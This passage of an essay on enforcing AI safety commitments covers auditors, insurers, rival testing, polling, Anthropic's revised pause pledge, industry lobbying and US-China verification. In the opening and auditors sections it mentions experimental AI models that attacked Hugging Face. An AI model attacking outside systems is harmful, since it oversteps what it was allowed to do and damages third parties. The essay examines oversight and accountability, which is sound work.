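A single resignation had a more visible effect on politicians. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced he was leaving the industry and accused his employer and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly. A senior colleague publicly agreed. Legislators who seldom spoke about AI then called for new rules, according to The Business Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*. The same week Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, asked OpenAI for details of the Hugging Face attack. That attack happened shortly before Coxon's warning and probably helped people take the warning seriously.

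### Auditors, insurers and rivals

Auditors could check a company's claims without relying on whistleblowers. Illinois became the first state to require outside safety audits of frontier developers, and in September 2026 California enacted rules on how independent auditors evaluate AI products. An auditor has a reason to be lenient when the company it audits pays its fee and can replace it the next year, so how strict audits are will depend largely on who appoints the auditors and whether they must publish serious findings.

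Insurers have a more direct interest because they would pay for some of the damage. An insurer can charge a careless developer more or refuse to cover it. In 2025 several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. Exclusion leaves developers or their customers to bear the loss, which may make them more careful, but it also removes insurers' reason to inspect their safeguards. The worst risks may be uninsurable. Athrappully reports that, according to the nonprofits' complaint, Anthropic told American financial regulators in November that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe.

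Rival developers have the expertise to find each other's failures and a commercial reason to publicise them. OpenAI and Anthropic have been negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's models. Fladgate reports that the agreement would cover only models already on sale, so it would not have covered the experimental models that attacked Hugging Face.

Competitors also share an interest in keeping others out. When Amodei proposed a narrow exemption from competition law so that developers could coordinate on safety, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission warned that this could look like "moat digging". The lawmakers who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws have suggested a pact on the pace of development, which outsiders would verify (KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026)). Verification would make it harder for the companies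 to use such a pact just to protect their market. None of the companies yet has a product that a stricter rule would help it sell, as DuPont had with its CFC substitutes.

### What voters think

Most Americans tell pollsters that they support AI regulation. In a Gallup poll in spring 2025, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly, while 9 per cent wanted it to develop AI as quickly as possible even if this meant fewer rules. In a 2024 Pew Research Center poll, 58 per cent worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21 per cent worried more that it would go too far. Both polls predate the incidents of 2026, so they may understate current concern.

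The polls are weaker evidence of how people vote. When Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words, very few mention technology of any kind. The Democrats who won Congress in 2026 have stressed the need to regulate AI, but voters were also weighing prices, immigration and Trump. The polls also included no questions about international commitments. Few voters are likely to know of the Seoul pledge, and the climate experiments suggest that even those who hear of a broken pledge object mainly to the policy rather than to the breach.

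### How Anthropic weakened its pledge

Anthropic's change to its safety policy is a useful test of what consequences a company faces for weakening a commitment. In 2023 it promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The new version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this general promise, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It promised instead to publish more about its plans and risks. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, argued that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead.

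The strongest objections came from people who already worked on AI safety. Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, found the change understandable but saw it as a sign that society was unprepared for catastrophic risks. The change fits poorly with Anthropic's Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks it could not contain, although both the Seoul text and SB 53 let companies revise their approach if they publicly explain why.

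Any financial cost to Anthropic was too small to see. Investors had valued the company at $380 billion earlier that month. By November, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*, it was planning a share sale that could value it at about $1.4 trillion. Police arrested five protesters outside its New York office that month, but they were objecting to the financial risks of the AI boom, not to the missing pledge.

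Anthropic suffered more for keeping one commitment than for weakening its pause promise. Three days after the policy change, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products because it refused to lift its limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Many consumers then took its side, and its chatbot rose to the top of Apple's American app chart. The dispute gave them something clear to react to, whereas the weaker pause promise changed nothing a customer would notice.

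### Who opposes enforcement

Developers and their investors are the main opposing constituency. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light national rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026. The industry is divided, but the opponents of stricter state laws started with much more money.

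Their influence is easiest to see in New York. The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. After heavy lobbying, the governor negotiated amendments that cut both maximums by 90%. Companies also use the courts. In December 2025 xAI sued to block a California law that would require developers to disclose information about their training data, which xAI regards as a trade secret (Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025)). Companies can target watchdogs too. During its dispute with Elon Musk in 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticized it, including the Midas Project.

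California has a financial reason to be cautious about enforcing AI safety commitments. The state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped turn its budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI anyway, but a governor or legislature that needs the tax revenue may be less willing to risk driving companies away.

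The opponents' most effective argument is that strict rules would help China overtake the United States. Trump used this concern in December 2025 to justify an order directing federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws. But earlier that year, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. Voters may find both positions attractive. In the Gallup survey, about four in five respondents also thought it at least somewhat important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

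The argument is strong against a long pause by one country alone, but much weaker against rules that take little time to follow, such as checking that a test environment is sealed or giving investigators a complete log. A Chinese laboratory would gain very little if OpenAI watched its own agents more closely. An agreement that bound both countries would also answer much of the argument, provided each could tell whether the other was complying.

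### When only one side has free courts and a free press

Suppose the United States and China agreed not to train models above a certain capability without outside inspection. If an American company broke the agreement, an employee could tell a newspaper, a senator could hold a hearing and, if domestic law covered the breach, an attorney general could sue. A Chinese employee would have few safe ways to speak out. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new virus, and withdrew the reprimand only after the virus had killed him. The Soviet Helsinki monitors were punished far more harshly.

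This difference makes an American promise more believable, because more people could expose a breach. It also means American opponents of an agreement could reasonably complain that their own companies would face lawsuits and leaks while Chinese violations stayed hidden. But journalists and courts would also find it hard to examine a classified American military project.

Outside inspection could reduce the imbalance. Suppose people at home have a 0.6 chance of exposing a breach in the United States but only 0.1 in China, and international inspectors independently have a 0.3 chance of finding one in either country. The overall chance of detection is then 0.72 in the United States (1 − 0.4 × 0.7) and 0.37 in China (1 − 0.9 × 0.7). If better inspection raises the inspectors' chance to 0.8, the overall chances become 0.92 and 0.82, and the gap falls from 35 percentage points to 10.

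Some Chinese institutions could still enforce a commitment against companies. Regulators stopped a share sale by the financial firm Ant Group in 2020 and fined its affiliate Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) the next year. The Cyberspace Administration also vets chatbots before companies offer them to the public. If China's leaders wanted AI developers to respect an agreement, these regulators could probably act faster than an American court. But they could not stop the leaders from breaking it.

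Chinese environmental groups show how citizens can take part within those limits. Since 2015 the law has let registered groups sue polluters, and the Institute of Public and Environmental Affairs in Beijing publishes official pollution data that foreign buyers use to question their suppliers. The central government tolerates this work partly because it helps control local officials and factories. In AI, the computer scientist Andrew Yao has signed international statements about catastrophic risks, and Concordia AI, a research and consulting group in Beijing, publishes assessments of leading models. Yao and Concordia AI can advise officials and supply technical evidence, but it would be dangerous for them to accuse the leadership of breaking its word.

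Chinese developers that want foreign customers can also be pressured from abroad. The EU's AI Office has powers over any company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe, including Chinese companies. Those powers would not cover a military laboratory or a model that a company keeps for use inside China.
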